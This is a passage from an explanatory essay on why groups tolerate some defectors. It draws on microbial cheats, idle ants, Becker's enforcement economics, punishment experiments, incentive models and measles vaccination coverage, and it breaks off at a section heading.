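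Even without cheats, cooperators have less time than other organisms for a rescuing mutant to appear. They need a minimum number of neighbours to supply enough of the public good, so a mutant that appears after the population has fallen below that number cannot save it. Cheats remove most of the remaining time, because they have already pushed the number of cooperators down to around the minimum before conditions worsen. In the simulations, cheats made rescue orders of magnitude less likely, and it happened only when cooperators had an enormous growth advantage over cheats at low density.

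The populations that survived had lost their cheats. When cheats also adapted to the new conditions, they crowded out the cooperators and both died out. Goldberg and Friedman adapted this part of their work from a model of yeast growing on sucrose, so it doesn't independently confirm what Sanchez and Gore saw, but it suggests that the same weakness would matter over evolutionary time.

### Bacteria that don't overproduce

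*Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, coordinates its public goods by quorum sensing. Each cell releases a signal molecule, and once enough has built up, the cells begin to secrete shared products, including enzymes that digest protein outside the cell. In *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms*, Popat, Crusz and colleagues (2012) mixed normal cells with mutants that do not respond to the signal.

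When the researchers grew both types together on plastic beads, starting with about 4 per cent mutants, the mutants increased relative to the normal cells. Adding purified enzyme to the liquid reduced their advantage. This would be expected if the mutants had been relying on enzyme that their neighbours produced, since added enzyme helps both types.

Unlike yeast on agar, these bacteria showed no sign of doing better with some cheats among them. Output fell as the share of cheats rose, and it fell further in biofilms, the slimy, structured layers in which most bacteria probably live, than among cells floating in liquid. Yeast cheats were useful only when the culture had some spatial structure, but structure made cheats more harmful in *Pseudomonas*, so structure alone can't make cheats useful.

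The decisive difference may be whether the cooperators are already doing too much. Popat and colleagues added synthetic signal to some of their liquid cultures, which made the normal cells cooperate more. Output rose, most clearly in cultures with few mutants. If the bacteria, like the yeast, had already been producing a wasteful surplus, the added signal should have lowered output.

Cheats also made the biofilms easier to kill. Films of normal cells withstood the antibiotic tobramycin, but the more cheating mutants a film contained, the less of it survived, which harms the bacteria and helps the patient. Liu and colleagues say researchers are developing synthetic viral cheats to suppress infections for much the same reason, but warn that such a treatment will be less useful if the cheats die out during a cycle.

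Counting cells can miss the harm that defectors do. When cells of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* run out of food, they gather into a small tower in which some cells die to form the stalk and others become spores. Some mutants cannot form stalk cells, so they become spores and rely on other cells to build the stalk. Medina, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success*, found that towers containing these mutants had shorter stalks and dispersed their spores less well. A researcher who counted only spores could mistake the loss of stalk cells for a gain. Mutants of this kind have not yet been found in nature.

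Laboratory experiments can also make cheating look more important than it is. *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which infects insects, has several variants of one quorum-sensing system. A rare variant might respond weakly to the signals around it and so contribute little, while still using what the common variant secretes. In *Optimal Response to Quorum-Sensing Signals Varies in Different Host Environments*, Zhou, Slamti and colleagues (2020) tested this idea first in ground-up insects, where variants did better when they were rare, as the idea predicts.

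The researchers then infected live insect larvae by mouth, which is how the bacterium normally gets in. In the larvae, the variants did better when they were common. Bacteria with no working version of the system also produced about as many spores there as normal bacteria. The cheating that was possible in a well-mixed flask apparently did not happen in the animal. Nearly all the evidence on microbial cheats, both useful and harmful, comes from flasks and plates, so this result is a reason to be cautious about both kinds.

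### Defectors that clear the ground

One simulation suggests that defectors can help cooperators survive. *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation* (Waite, Cannistra and Shou, 2015) models microbes that live at 144 sites and occasionally migrate between them. Cooperators release a resource that every cell needs. Defectors release none and always grow faster than cooperators at the same site. Cooperators sometimes mutate into defectors.

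When every site starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, the defectors take over, the resource runs out, and the populations at nearly all the sites die out. But occasionally the last defector at a site happens to die before the last cooperator. The remaining cooperators then recover, and some of them migrate to the sites that defectors have emptied. A cooperator can found a new population there, but a defector arriving alone starves. Cooperators lasted to the end in 15 of 133 runs with moderate migration and in none of the 131 runs without migration.

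So far, defectors have only saved cooperators from a disaster that defectors caused. When every site was occupied, cooperators survived more often if the simulation started without defectors.

More surprisingly, in simulations where half the sites began empty, cooperators survived more often if half the original cells were defectors. When cooperators started alone, they filled all the sites at about the same time. Mutant defectors then spread through all the sites at about the same time, and the sites collapsed together, leaving cooperators nowhere to escape to. When defectors were present from the start, the populations at newly settled sites rose and fell at different times, so cooperators usually had somewhere to go.

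This benefit is real, but it depends on defection being unavoidable. If cooperators never mutated into defectors, they wouldn't need staggered collapses to survive. The simulations also showed an alternative to early defectors, which was to halve the amount of resource that each cooperator could release. This greatly improved the cooperators' chances. Releasing too little was fatal, but a very large supply mostly helped defectors multiply.

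Waite and colleagues simulated processes that microbiologists have observed or could measure, including random births and deaths in small populations. But these are still simulations, and they measure whether cooperation survives. They do not show that a surviving population with defectors produces more than one that could stay free of them.

### Idle ants as a reserve

Idle ants are much better candidates for protecting a group in a crisis than yeast cells that lack SUC2. An ant that has stood still all week can pick up a larva and feed it, but a yeast cell without the gene can't start making invertase when producers run short.

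In many colonies of ants, bees, wasps and termites, at least half the workers are inactive at any one time. The usual explanation is that they form a reserve that can take over when other workers die or the workload rises.

In *Lazy workers are necessary for long-term sustainability in insect societies*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2016) simulated colonies of 75 workers that wandered over a grid where tasks appeared. Tasks became more urgent the longer they were left undone. Each worker acted only on tasks whose urgency exceeded her threshold, and she had to rest after finishing one. In one kind of colony, all workers had the same threshold and would take on any new task they came across. In the other, thresholds varied, so some workers did nothing until a task had been left undone for a while.

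Simulated ant colonies with varied thresholds always completed fewer tasks than colonies of equally eager workers, but they lasted longer if workers needed time to recover. Equally eager workers could all be exhausted at once. If the ants recovered immediately, both kinds of colony lasted equally long.

The result depends heavily on the simulation's rule that a colony dies as soon as nobody completes a task in a single time step. Hasegawa and colleagues defend this rule by pointing to termite eggs, which soon die of infection if workers stop cleaning them. Even so, the rule makes survival depend on work never stopping, regardless of how much gets done in total. A colony that could survive a short interruption would presumably gain less from its idle workers, and the work they failed to do would matter more.

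The same researchers also watched eight laboratory colonies of the ant *Myrmica kotokui*, each with 150 workers. In every colony, the least active tenth of the workers tended to do more when the most active tenth did less. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of about −0.13, and doesn't show that the colonies lived longer as a result.

Removing ants is a more direct test. For *Who needs 'lazy' workers?* (2017), Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus collected 20 colonies of the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus* and painted each worker with its own combination of colours. They filmed the colonies and recorded what every ant did, second by second. On average, workers spent about 61 per cent of their time motionless and 17 per cent on recognizable tasks. They then removed a fifth of the workers from each colony, choosing either the most active, the most inactive or a random selection.

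In the five colonies that lost their most active workers, activity returned to its earlier level within a week. Many of the ants that took over had previously been idle or had wandered around the nest without a clear task. Earlier tests on honey bees, bumble bees and wasps had found no such response from truly inactive workers, so this was the first good evidence that a reserve of inactive workers could replace lost ones. Such a reserve may not exist in every species.

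The nine colonies that lost their most inactive workers had not replaced them after two weeks. If colonies needed a reserve of inactive workers from day to day, we would expect them to refill it. Charbonneau and colleagues suggest that a colony can manage without a reserve for a time and may rebuild it only as new workers grow up.

They measured activity, not the growth or survival of the colonies. The experiment therefore shows that idle ants can step in, but not whether a colony with many idle ants does better than one in which nearly all work. *Explaining workers’ inactivity in social colonies from first principles* notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody had quantified the benefit of such a reserve.

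The reserve is also surprisingly large. Charbonneau and colleagues note that 50 to 70 per cent of social insects are inactive at any time, while temporary, standby and similar workers make up roughly 7 to 11 per cent of the human labour force. Perhaps ants need a larger reserve because their environment is less predictable. But some workers may be inactive for other reasons, such as storing food in their bodies or being too young and fragile to do much. *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups* argues that chance can also leave some workers inactive, assuming that colonies have no control over how their workers perform.

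### Are idle ants defectors?

The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* has no queens. Females reproduce asexually, and ordinarily each of them both lays eggs and shares in the colony's work. Some colonies also contain a lineage of true cheats that lay more eggs and do little of the work, which leaves their nestmates worse off.

Shigeto Dobata and Kazuki Tsuji studied these ants in the laboratory and found that those that did not work lived longer and depended on those that did, according to Ryukyu Shimpo's *Researchers find that ants that do not work live longer* (2013). The newspaper described this as the first public goods dilemma found outside humans and microorganisms. The findings do not suggest that the cheats make up for the damage by helping the colony in some other way.

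At a brief glance, the two nests would look much the same, with some ants working and others idle. Telling a reserve from a cheat requires knowing what the idle ant does when the colony needs her and what she does with the effort she saves. A *Temnothorax* worker that takes over after the foragers disappear, and has no offspring of her own, isn't withholding anything the colony needs. Evidence that such workers protect a colony is therefore evidence for keeping spare capacity.

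An idle ant is harder to classify when she both serves herself and helps the colony. A worker who stays out of danger, saves her energy and lays her own eggs is defecting, even if she would also help in an emergency. Charbonneau and colleagues cite two earlier studies that supported selfishness as an explanation for idleness and three that did not.

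## What it costs to suppress free-riding

Idle ants and yeast cells without invertase may help the groups they live in, but most defectors do harm. The usual reason to tolerate some of them is that removing them would take more resources than it would save. Economists recommend increasing enforcement only as long as the added benefit exceeds the added cost, which can mean leaving many defectors alone even if none of them are useful.

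### How many offences to permit

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished". His answer was to add enforcement until the next unit costs as much as the harm it prevents.

Suppose 120 people a day drop litter in a park, and each piece harms other visitors by 3 units more than it benefits the person who dropped it. One warden cuts the number of litterers to a half, two cut it to a third, and so on.

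| Wardens | Litterers | Harm, at 3 each | Wages, at 40 each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| 1 | 60 | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| 2 | 40 | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 120 | 210 |
| 4 | 24 | 72 | 160 | 232 |

The second warden prevents harm worth 60 for a wage of 40. A third would prevent only 30, so the park should stop at two wardens and tolerate the remaining 40 litterers. Like the bus company's fare-dodgers, those 40 do no good. If wardens cost 10 instead of 40, the park should hire five, which would leave 20 litterers.

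Becker's own formula for the total loss to society has more parts:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O

Here O is the number of offences, and D is the harm they do minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, which rises with the probability of conviction *p*. Each convicted offender loses *f* to the punishment, and *b* converts that loss into a cost to society. A fine only moves money from one person to another, so *b* is about zero. A prison term requires guards and buildings on top of the offender's loss, so *b* is above 1.

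For an offence that carries a fixed fine, the best probability of conviction satisfies

D′(O) + C_O = −C_p / O_p

where C_O, C_p and O_p are rates of change. The left side is what society saves when there is one offence fewer, counting both the harm and the cost of handling the case. The right side is the cost of raising *p* by just enough to prevent that offence.

A population might spend less on enforcement by catching very few offenders and fining them enormously. Becker showed that this would minimize the loss if offenders cared only about the average punishment, which is the chance of conviction, *p*, times the fine, *f*. But the crime statistics Becker cited suggested that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty, and judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is extreme. An enormous fine also does great harm to anyone wrongly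 convicted.

Becker's formula can also describe useful offences, such as a parent parking illegally to rush a sick child into hospital. D is the harm minus the offender's gain, so it can fall as such offences increase. Society would want some of them even if enforcement were free and perfect. For most of the essay, however, Becker considers only offences whose harm exceeds the gain, where the only reason to tolerate an offence is the cost of preventing it.

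The cost of suppressing free-riding can be a large part of the total cost of free-riding. Becker quotes a US government commission's estimate that crime cost the country about $21 billion in 1965. About $6 billion of this, or 29 per cent, was spent on police, courts, prisons and private protection, and Becker thought even that figure was too low.

### When players punish each other

In many experiments on cooperation, the players themselves punish free-riders. Suppose four players can put tokens into a common pot, where each token grows to 1.6, and they share the result equally. Each contributed token then adds 0.6 to the group's total earnings. If a player can spend 1 token to take 3 from a free-rider, each punishment reduces that total by 4. The group comes out ahead only if the punishment leads to nearly seven extra tokens of contributions, now or later. The group recovers the loss at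 once if the punishment scares the free-rider into contributing 20 tokens every round, but never recovers it if the free-rider ignores the punishment or retaliates.

In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Anna Dreber, David Rand and colleagues had pairs of people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with punishment as a third option. The option made cooperation more common but did not raise average earnings, and the players who earned most tended to punish least.

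*When Punishment Pays* objects that this design could hardly have produced any other result. Players could punish only instead of cooperating, whereas in most experiments they punish afterwards. Each player also had only one partner, and could respond to that partner's defection by defecting. In a larger group, defecting hurts everyone, including those who contributed, so a way to punish only the free-rider is more useful.

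The objection is a good reason not to generalize from pairs to groups, but it doesn't show that punishment works in pairs. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, paired strong players with weak ones to test whether punishment works better when its target is less able to retaliate. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well had no further benefit, and sometimes made them more likely to defect and retaliate.

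Punishment often lowers earnings in larger groups too. Engelmann and Nikiforakis list several public goods experiments in which it did, but note that earnings tended to rise over time, as they did in the forty-round game described earlier. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton therefore ran a longer game in 2008, with fixed groups playing 50 rounds. The groups that could punish contributed more and earned more than those that could not.

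Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* quotes Gächter's explanation that "punishment just works as a threat". Once free-riders know that punishers are around, the punishers rarely have to act. The threat weakened in the last round. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that some players then risked free-riding and others punished without facing retaliation. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also point out that Gächter and colleagues allowed only a limited set of punishment strategies. In an office or a village, people who are punished can usually find out who did it and take revenge.

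*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test so far. The researchers varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. In total, 7,100 people played under 360 conditions, half with punishment and half without. The researchers ran many conditions once each in the first wave, then a smaller number of new ones 8 to 12 times each in the second.

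The researchers measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Earnings, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Earnings, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

On average, punishment raised contributions and lowered earnings, although the fall in earnings in the second wave was small enough to be due to chance. Without punishments or rewards, earnings on this scale would equal the share contributed, so the extra contributions in the first wave were worth about 0.07. Since earnings fell by 0.08, the punishments must have cost roughly 0.15, about twice the value of the extra contributions.

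The effect of punishment varied widely around the average. In the second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one condition and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Whether players could talk to each other was by far the best predictor of how well a group with punishment would do. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that groups that can talk agree on what they expect from each other and coordinate their punishments, so that nobody gets punished arbitrarily or many times over.

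Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk, and the improvement was smaller if they could see each other's earnings. This complicates the claim that punishment benefits groups in the long run. However, the longest games had 30 rounds, so the experiment can't rule out that punishment would become more effective by round 50 in groups that couldn't talk.

Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict how the groups in the second wave would do with punishment. Participants were told the rules and how similar groups did without punishment. None of the 553 predicted more accurately than a statistical model fitted to the first wave, and the academics did no better than the public. A manager who introduces fines because they seem likely to help therefore runs a real risk of being wrong.

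In the mathematical model in Cooney's (2024) *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model of Cultural Multilevel Selection*, strengthening punishment sometimes lowered the population's long-run payoff before raising it. The model has groups made up of defectors and punishing cooperators compete in pairs. Perhaps moderate punishment reduces payoffs considerably while leaving many defectors in place.

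### Institutions that pay for cooperation

An institution, rather than the players themselves, can reward cooperators or punish defectors. Han and colleagues modelled 50 agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 2, R = 1, S = −1 and P = 0. At each step, one agent compares its payoff with another's and tends to copy the more successful strategy. About once in a thousand steps, it switches at random instead. Han and colleagues averaged welfare over the long run.

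With these payoffs and no incentives, the average payoff equals the share of cooperators. Defectors therefore never raise welfare directly. Yet in two of the cases that Han and colleagues examined, welfare was highest well short of full cooperation:

| | Inefficient reward | Efficient punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of spending 1 | A cooperator gains 0.7 | A defector loses 3 |
| Best size of incentive | About 1.2 | About 1.6 |
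| Cooperation at that size | About 50% | About 80% |

Larger incentives increased cooperation but reduced welfare in both cases, for different reasons. A reward of 1.2 costs the institution 1.71, so 0.51 is lost on each one. The institution has to reward every cooperator, so its costs rise as cooperation spreads. If everyone cooperated, this loss would cancel half of their gains from cooperating.

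Each time someone defects, a penalty of 1.6 takes 1.6 from the defector and 0.53 from the institution, a total loss of 2.13. A harsher penalty makes defection rarer but increases the loss from each remaining defection. Past a certain point, the larger loss per defection outweighs the drop in defections.

The 50 per cent figure is an average over time. Since agents so rarely switch at random, the population probably spends much of that time with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. The result shows that an institution with a leaky reward scheme should accept occasional collapses in cooperation, because preventing every collapse would cost more than it saves. It doesn't show that a population of half cooperators and half defectors does well.

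If rewards reached cooperators without any loss, there was no longer a reason to limit them, because welfare rose with the size of the reward up to a threshold and then levelled off. If each unit spent was worth more than one unit to the cooperator, the largest reward gave the highest welfare.

Han and colleagues also modeled enforcement by the agents themselves. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward did, but reward usually produced more welfare. Making each punishment more harmful, while the punisher gave up the same amount, usually lowered welfare. But in Alsobay and colleagues' experiments, the harm done per coin spent on punishment barely helped predict how well a group would do. One possible reason is that people can punish less often when each punishment does more harm, whereas the punishers in the model punish every defector they meet.

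### A welfare sum that stops at full cooperation

Nguyen and colleagues derived formulas for a similar model and proved that welfare can peak at a limited incentive even if rewards are free of loss. This appears to be a stronger argument against aiming for full cooperation, but it depends on how they add up welfare.

The calculation starts with either one cooperator among defectors or one defector among cooperators, and adds up welfare at each step until all agents behave the same way. The sum covers every mixed population, from one with a single cooperator to one with a single defector, but leaves out the best state in the game, in which everyone cooperates.

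In the donation game, let *c* be the cooperator's cost and *b* its partner's benefit. If the institution spends θ on each cooperator, and each unit spent is worth *a* units to the cooperator, the sum is

SW(θ) = [b − c + (a − 1)θ] × K(θ)

where K(θ) is the number of cooperators at each step, added up over all the steps until the population is uniform. If the reward is free of loss, *a* equals 1 and the bracket is just b − c. The size of the reward can then affect the sum only through K.

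Nguyen and colleagues proved that K rises with the reward up to a point and then falls. It falls because a large reward brings the population to full cooperation sooner, and nothing is added to K after that. K is largest when the reward roughly cancels the advantage of defecting. Agents then have little reason to copy one strategy over the other, so the population drifts for a long time before it becomes uniform.

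For 100 agents who nearly always copy the better strategy, the formulas give a sum about 40 per cent lower under a generous reward than under one that exactly cancels the advantage of defecting. But a population with the generous reward would spend more time in full cooperation, at no net cost. When Han and colleagues averaged over every state, including full cooperation, they found no such fall.

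Leaving out the final state therefore lowers the apparent optimum for loss-free rewards. For leaky rewards, it is less clear whether the omission raises or lowers the optimum, because the sum also leaves out the cost of rewarding everyone for as long as full cooperation lasts. Han and colleagues' result shows that there is still a reason to limit such rewards.

The omission particularly disadvantages punishment, which costs nothing when everyone cooperates. Nguyen and colleagues found that the best level of punishment was often zero, and they made the benefit of cooperating 25 times its cost to find a case where it wasn't. In a population of 100, their formula ranks reward above equally efficient punishment even if each unit spent changes the recipient's payoff by only 0.09. Some of that advantage is probably due to counting all the punishments on the way to full cooperation but leaving out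 the later period when no one needs to be punished.

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, used the same sum, but they also ran simulations that don't depend on it, in which 10,000 agents on a grid played with their four neighbours. Among reward schemes that kept at least about 90 per cent of the agents cooperating, welfare was sometimes higher when the institution paid each cooperator more than the cheapest scheme did. An institution that aims to maximise welfare may therefore need to spend more than one that aims to secure cooperation at the lowest cost.

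### When the enforcer makes mistakes

The institutions in these models always know who cooperated. Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer (2026) drop that assumption in *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation*. In their model, a government taxes everyone's income and pays a bonus to agents it believes to be cooperators. It judges each agent correctly with probability *p*, so some cooperators receive no bonus and some defectors receive one.

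Each agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with *n* randomly chosen partners per round. With a bonus of *b*, the two strategies earn the same when the share of cooperators is

f* = [b(2p − 1) − n(P − S)] / [n(T − R − P + S)]

With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, four partners, a bonus of 17 and an accuracy of 0.7, the numerator is 17 × 0.4 − 4 × 1 = 2.8 and the denominator is 4 × (5 − 3 − 1 + 0) = 4. So f* is 2.8 / 4, or 70 per cent.

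When 70 per cent of agents cooperate, a cooperator earns 8.4 from its partners and an average bonus of 11.9, while a defector earns 15.2 from its partners and an average bonus of 5.1, given by mistake, so both total 20.3. Cooperating earns more than defecting when fewer than 70 per cent cooperate, and less when more do. Vaccario and colleagues describe this share, f*, as the minimum level of cooperation needed to equalize incomes. If agents always choose the strategy that earns more, it is also the stable share of cooperators.

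The 30 per cent who defect do not benefit the population, since the game itself yields 10.44 per agent at this mix and would yield 12 if everyone cooperated. Paying the bonuses would require a tax of about 49 per cent of everyone's income, before administrative costs, and about 16 per cent of the bonus money would go to defectors.

Small changes in accuracy can greatly change how many agents cooperate. With the same bonus, nobody cooperates if accuracy is below about 62 per cent, and everyone does if it is above about 74 per cent. The government could also reach full cooperation at 70 per cent accuracy by raising the bonus to 20. So mistaken identification doesn't by itself prevent full cooperation, at least if agents always choose the option with the highest payoff and the government can afford the bonus.

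Vaccario and colleagues then let agents make mistakes too. The agents usually choose the better-paid strategy, but they make more mistakes when the difference in pay is small. To keep nearly all of them cooperating, the bonus must be large enough to make mistakes rare, and getting the last few per cent to cooperate is very expensive. The table assumes 70 per cent accuracy and sets the model's rationality parameter to 1.

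| Share of cooperators | Bonus if agents never err | Bonus if agents sometimes err |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17.0 | 19.1 |
| 95% | 19.5 | 26.9 |
| 99% | 19.9 | 31.4 |
| 99.9% | 20.0 | 37.3 |
| 100% | 20.0 | No finite bonus is enough |

Better identification would reduce the bonus needed, but it also costs money. In the model, the cost per agent is log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the accuracy. This is zero when identification is no better than a coin toss and grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. The same tax revenue must pay for identification, bonuses and repairing the damage that defectors do, so past a certain accuracy, each improvement costs more than it saves in bonuses. The government can therefore sustain the most cooperation when identification is imperfect and some defectors remain.

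Cooperation also depends on how the government responds to changes. Vaccario and colleagues first tested three policies, ignoring the cost of identification. When the government relaxed its checks whenever cooperation was high, the population ended up with either 35 per cent cooperators or almost none, depending on where it started. When the government adjusted its checks to aim for 60 per cent cooperation, cooperation swung endlessly between about 40 and 80 per cent. The best policy was to keep increasing the accuracy of checks for as long as anyone defected, which led to high, stable cooperation.

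Once the government had to pay for identification, pushing for the highest level it could sustain became dangerous. In three of four simulated runs that started near the best point, the government spent so much on identification that it ran short of money for bonuses, and cooperation fell to zero. Keeping accuracy fixed at its best value was more reliable, though even this failed if too few agents cooperated at the start.

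Mistakes also do more damage as defectors become rarer. Suppose 990 of 1,000 agents cooperate and the government is still right 70 per cent of the time. It would deny the bonus to 297 cooperators and correctly deny it to seven defectors. If it used fines instead, it would fine 297 innocent agents to catch those seven. When defectors are few, harm to the wrongly accused can easily be the largest drawback of suppression.

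### Measles vaccination

In vaccination, the harm free-riders do depends on how many there are and where they live. People who vaccinate their children help protect others, including babies who are too young for the vaccine. A family that could vaccinate but relies on everyone else's immunity is free-riding, whatever its reasons.

Let R₀ be the number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune and people mix evenly, one case infects R₀(1 − v) others. An outbreak dies out if this number is below 1, which requires

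v > 1 − 1/R₀

Measles is extremely contagious. If its R₀ is 15, about 93 per cent of the population must be immune to prevent sustained spread. Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97 per cent of the people who get them, so about 96 per cent of the population needs both doses. Only about 4 per cent can go without the vaccine, and that includes people who can't have it for medical reasons.

If the unvaccinated are few and evenly spread, they do little harm to others, because each imported case soon runs out of people to infect. Refusing vaccination doesn't make anyone healthier, but tracking down the last refusers would then cost a lot and prevent few infections.

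Clustering can let an outbreak grow even when average immunity is high. If 95 per cent of a region's people are immune and everyone mixes evenly, one case infects an average of 0.75 others and the outbreak fades. The regional average is also 95 per cent if a tenth of the population lives in a close-knit community where only 68 per cent are immune, and 98 per cent are immune everywhere else. But a case inside that community infects nearly five others if its members mostly meet each other.

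West Texas had an outbreak of this kind in 2025. The state health department counted 762 cases between January and August, and two children died. More than half of the cases were in Gaines County, where only about 82 per cent of kindergartners had received both doses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put national coverage among kindergartners at 92.5 per cent for the 2024–25 school year. Another outbreak, centred on Spartanburg County, South Carolina, began in autumn 2025 and passed the Texas total in January 2026.

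Average coverage is therefore a poor guide to where a health department following Becker's rule should spend money. Persuading a hundred families to vaccinate could prevent many infections in a community like the one in Gaines County, but almost none in a well-vaccinated city. The department could reasonably spend heavily on clusters of refusers and leave the scattered ones alone.

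## Evolutionary models in which defectors keep cooperation alive

Removing the last few defectors can take more resources than it saves, and some evolutionary models suggest another reason to leave them alone. Once no defectors remain, agents that check on their partners gain nothing by it, and agents that trust everyone can gradually replace them. The population then has no defence when a defector next appears. Defectors in these models help by making it worthwhile to keep checking, whereas in Waite and colleagues' simulations they helped by emptying sites where cooperators could settle.

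### How cooperators lose their vigilance

Suppose agents play ten rounds with each partner. In each round, an agent can give up 1 point to give its partner 2. Defectors never do this, and unconditional cooperators always do. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It loses 0.2 points per partner for keeping track of those moves.

| Payoff over ten rounds | With a tit-for-tat player | With an unconditional cooperator | With a defector |
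|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat player | 9.8 | 9.8 | −1.2 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Defector | 2 | 20 | 0 |

If agents tend to copy whoever earns more, the population can go through a cycle:

1. Nearly everyone defects. If tit-for-tat players happen to reach about 13 per cent of the population, they meet each other often enough to earn more than defectors.
2. Tit-for-tat spreads and the defectors disappear.
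3. Unconditional cooperators now earn 10 per partner and tit-for-tat players earn 9.8, so checking declines.
4. Once unconditional cooperators exceed about 44 per cent, a defector that turns up earns more than anyone else.
5. Defectors multiply. If too few tit-for-tat players are left to stop them, cooperation collapses.

The payoff that cooperators lose by checking speeds up the third step, but the cycle doesn't depend on that loss. If checking involved no loss, the two kinds of cooperator would have equal payoffs in the absence of defectors. Their shares of the population would then change by chance, which biologists call neutral drift, and unconditional cooperators could still become common enough for defectors to return.

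*Partial Compliance* (Jiborn, 2007), an essay on moral norms, points out that drift can also undermine universal defection. A cautious version of tit-for-tat defects first and cooperates only after its partner has cooperated. Among defectors it behaves exactly like them, so it can become common by chance. Ordinary tit-for-tat players can then establish themselves by cooperating with it.

The population may spend more time in one of the two states than in the other. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) studied a similar set of three strategies in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*. They proved that a large population spends virtually all its time in universal defection if agents almost never try a strategy at random.

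### How many defectors make checking pay

A steady supply of defectors can interrupt the cycle at the third step. An unconditional cooperator loses 10 to a defector. A tit-for-tat player loses only 1, because the defector exploits it only in the first round, but it also loses 0.2 by checking each partner, whether or not that partner defects. If a share *d* of partners defect, checking prevents an average loss of 9*d* per partner, so it raises an agent's payoff when 9*d* > 0.2, or when *d* is above about 2.2 per cent.

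More generally, let *k* be the cost of checking one partner, *m* the number of rounds and ℓ the loss per round when a defector exploits a cooperator. Checking pays if

d > k / [ℓ(m − 1)]

With 100 rounds per partner, 0.2 per cent defectors would be enough, while two rounds would require 20 per cent. With only one round, tit-for-tat is never worthwhile, because an agent finds out about a defector too late to respond.

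The defectors that keep checking worthwhile also lower everyone else's earnings. If 3 per cent of the population always defects and the rest play tit-for-tat, a tit-for-tat player averages 9.47 per partner, slightly more than the 9.40 that an unconditional cooperator would earn, so checking survives. But the population averages 9.24, compared with 10 if everyone cooperated unconditionally. Keeping the defectors raises long-run welfare only if the population would otherwise spend more than about 8 per cent of its time in collapse, with everyone earning nothing.

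The defectors in this example earn just 1.94 per partner. Agents would soon stop copying them, so something has to keep replacing them.

### Agents that cannot cooperate

Some defectors may be individuals that would cooperate if they could. An animal that has found no food has none to share, whatever strategy it inherited. Biologists call such individuals phenotypic defectors. Because they still pass on cooperative strategies, natural selection can't get rid of them by favouring cooperation. Lotem, Fishman and Stone introduced them into models of cooperation in 1999 as a possible stabilizing force, and Sherratt and Roberts applied the idea in 2001 to partners who meet repeatedly.

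In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) tested how much defectors help sustain cooperation. The simulation had 10,000 agents in groups of 100, and each agent could give up 1 unit of payoff to give another agent 2. Most pairs had little chance to return a favour, so agents relied on reputation. An agent had a good score if it had helped at its last opportunity and a bad score if it had refused. Some strategies helped everyone, some helped only agents with acceptable scores, and one helped nobody.

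When agents met at random, cooperation rose and fell in cycles and averaged 52 per cent. Roberts then made a tenth of the agents in each generation unable to help, regardless of their strategy. This steadied the cycles and raised cooperation to a moderately high level, even though fewer agents could help.

But other changes worked better or needed no defectors:

| Change to the simulation | Share of moves that were cooperative |
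|---|---|
| None: agents meet at random | 52% |
| Agents can choose whom to help | 96% |
| Agents can choose, and 10% cannot cooperate | 81% |
| Agents meet at random, but refusing a defector does not harm one's reputation | 85% |

When agents could choose whom to help, adding phenotypic defectors lowered cooperation by 15 percentage points. The agents that were able to help must have done so on only about 90 per cent of their moves, so the defectors made them less cooperative too. In this model, the population's total gain is proportional to the number of helpful acts, so welfare also fell.

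The last row of the table uses a rule called standing, which corrects a flaw in the original scoring system. Under that system, an agent that refuses to help a defector gets a bad score, so it is penalized for vigilance in addition to the effort of checking. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, found that once agents make errors, standing can sustain this kind of cooperation but simple scoring can't. Standing requires more information, because an agent must know whom its partner refused to help.

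Choosing partners doesn't completely solve the problem of declining vigilance. When Roberts let choosiness itself evolve, only about half the agents remained choosy, and occasional invasions by defectors brought average cooperation down to 88 per cent. Even so, cooperation persisted without a permanent supply of defectors. It still averaged 80 per cent when each partner an agent rejected halved that agent's chance of playing at all.

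### Random switching and variety

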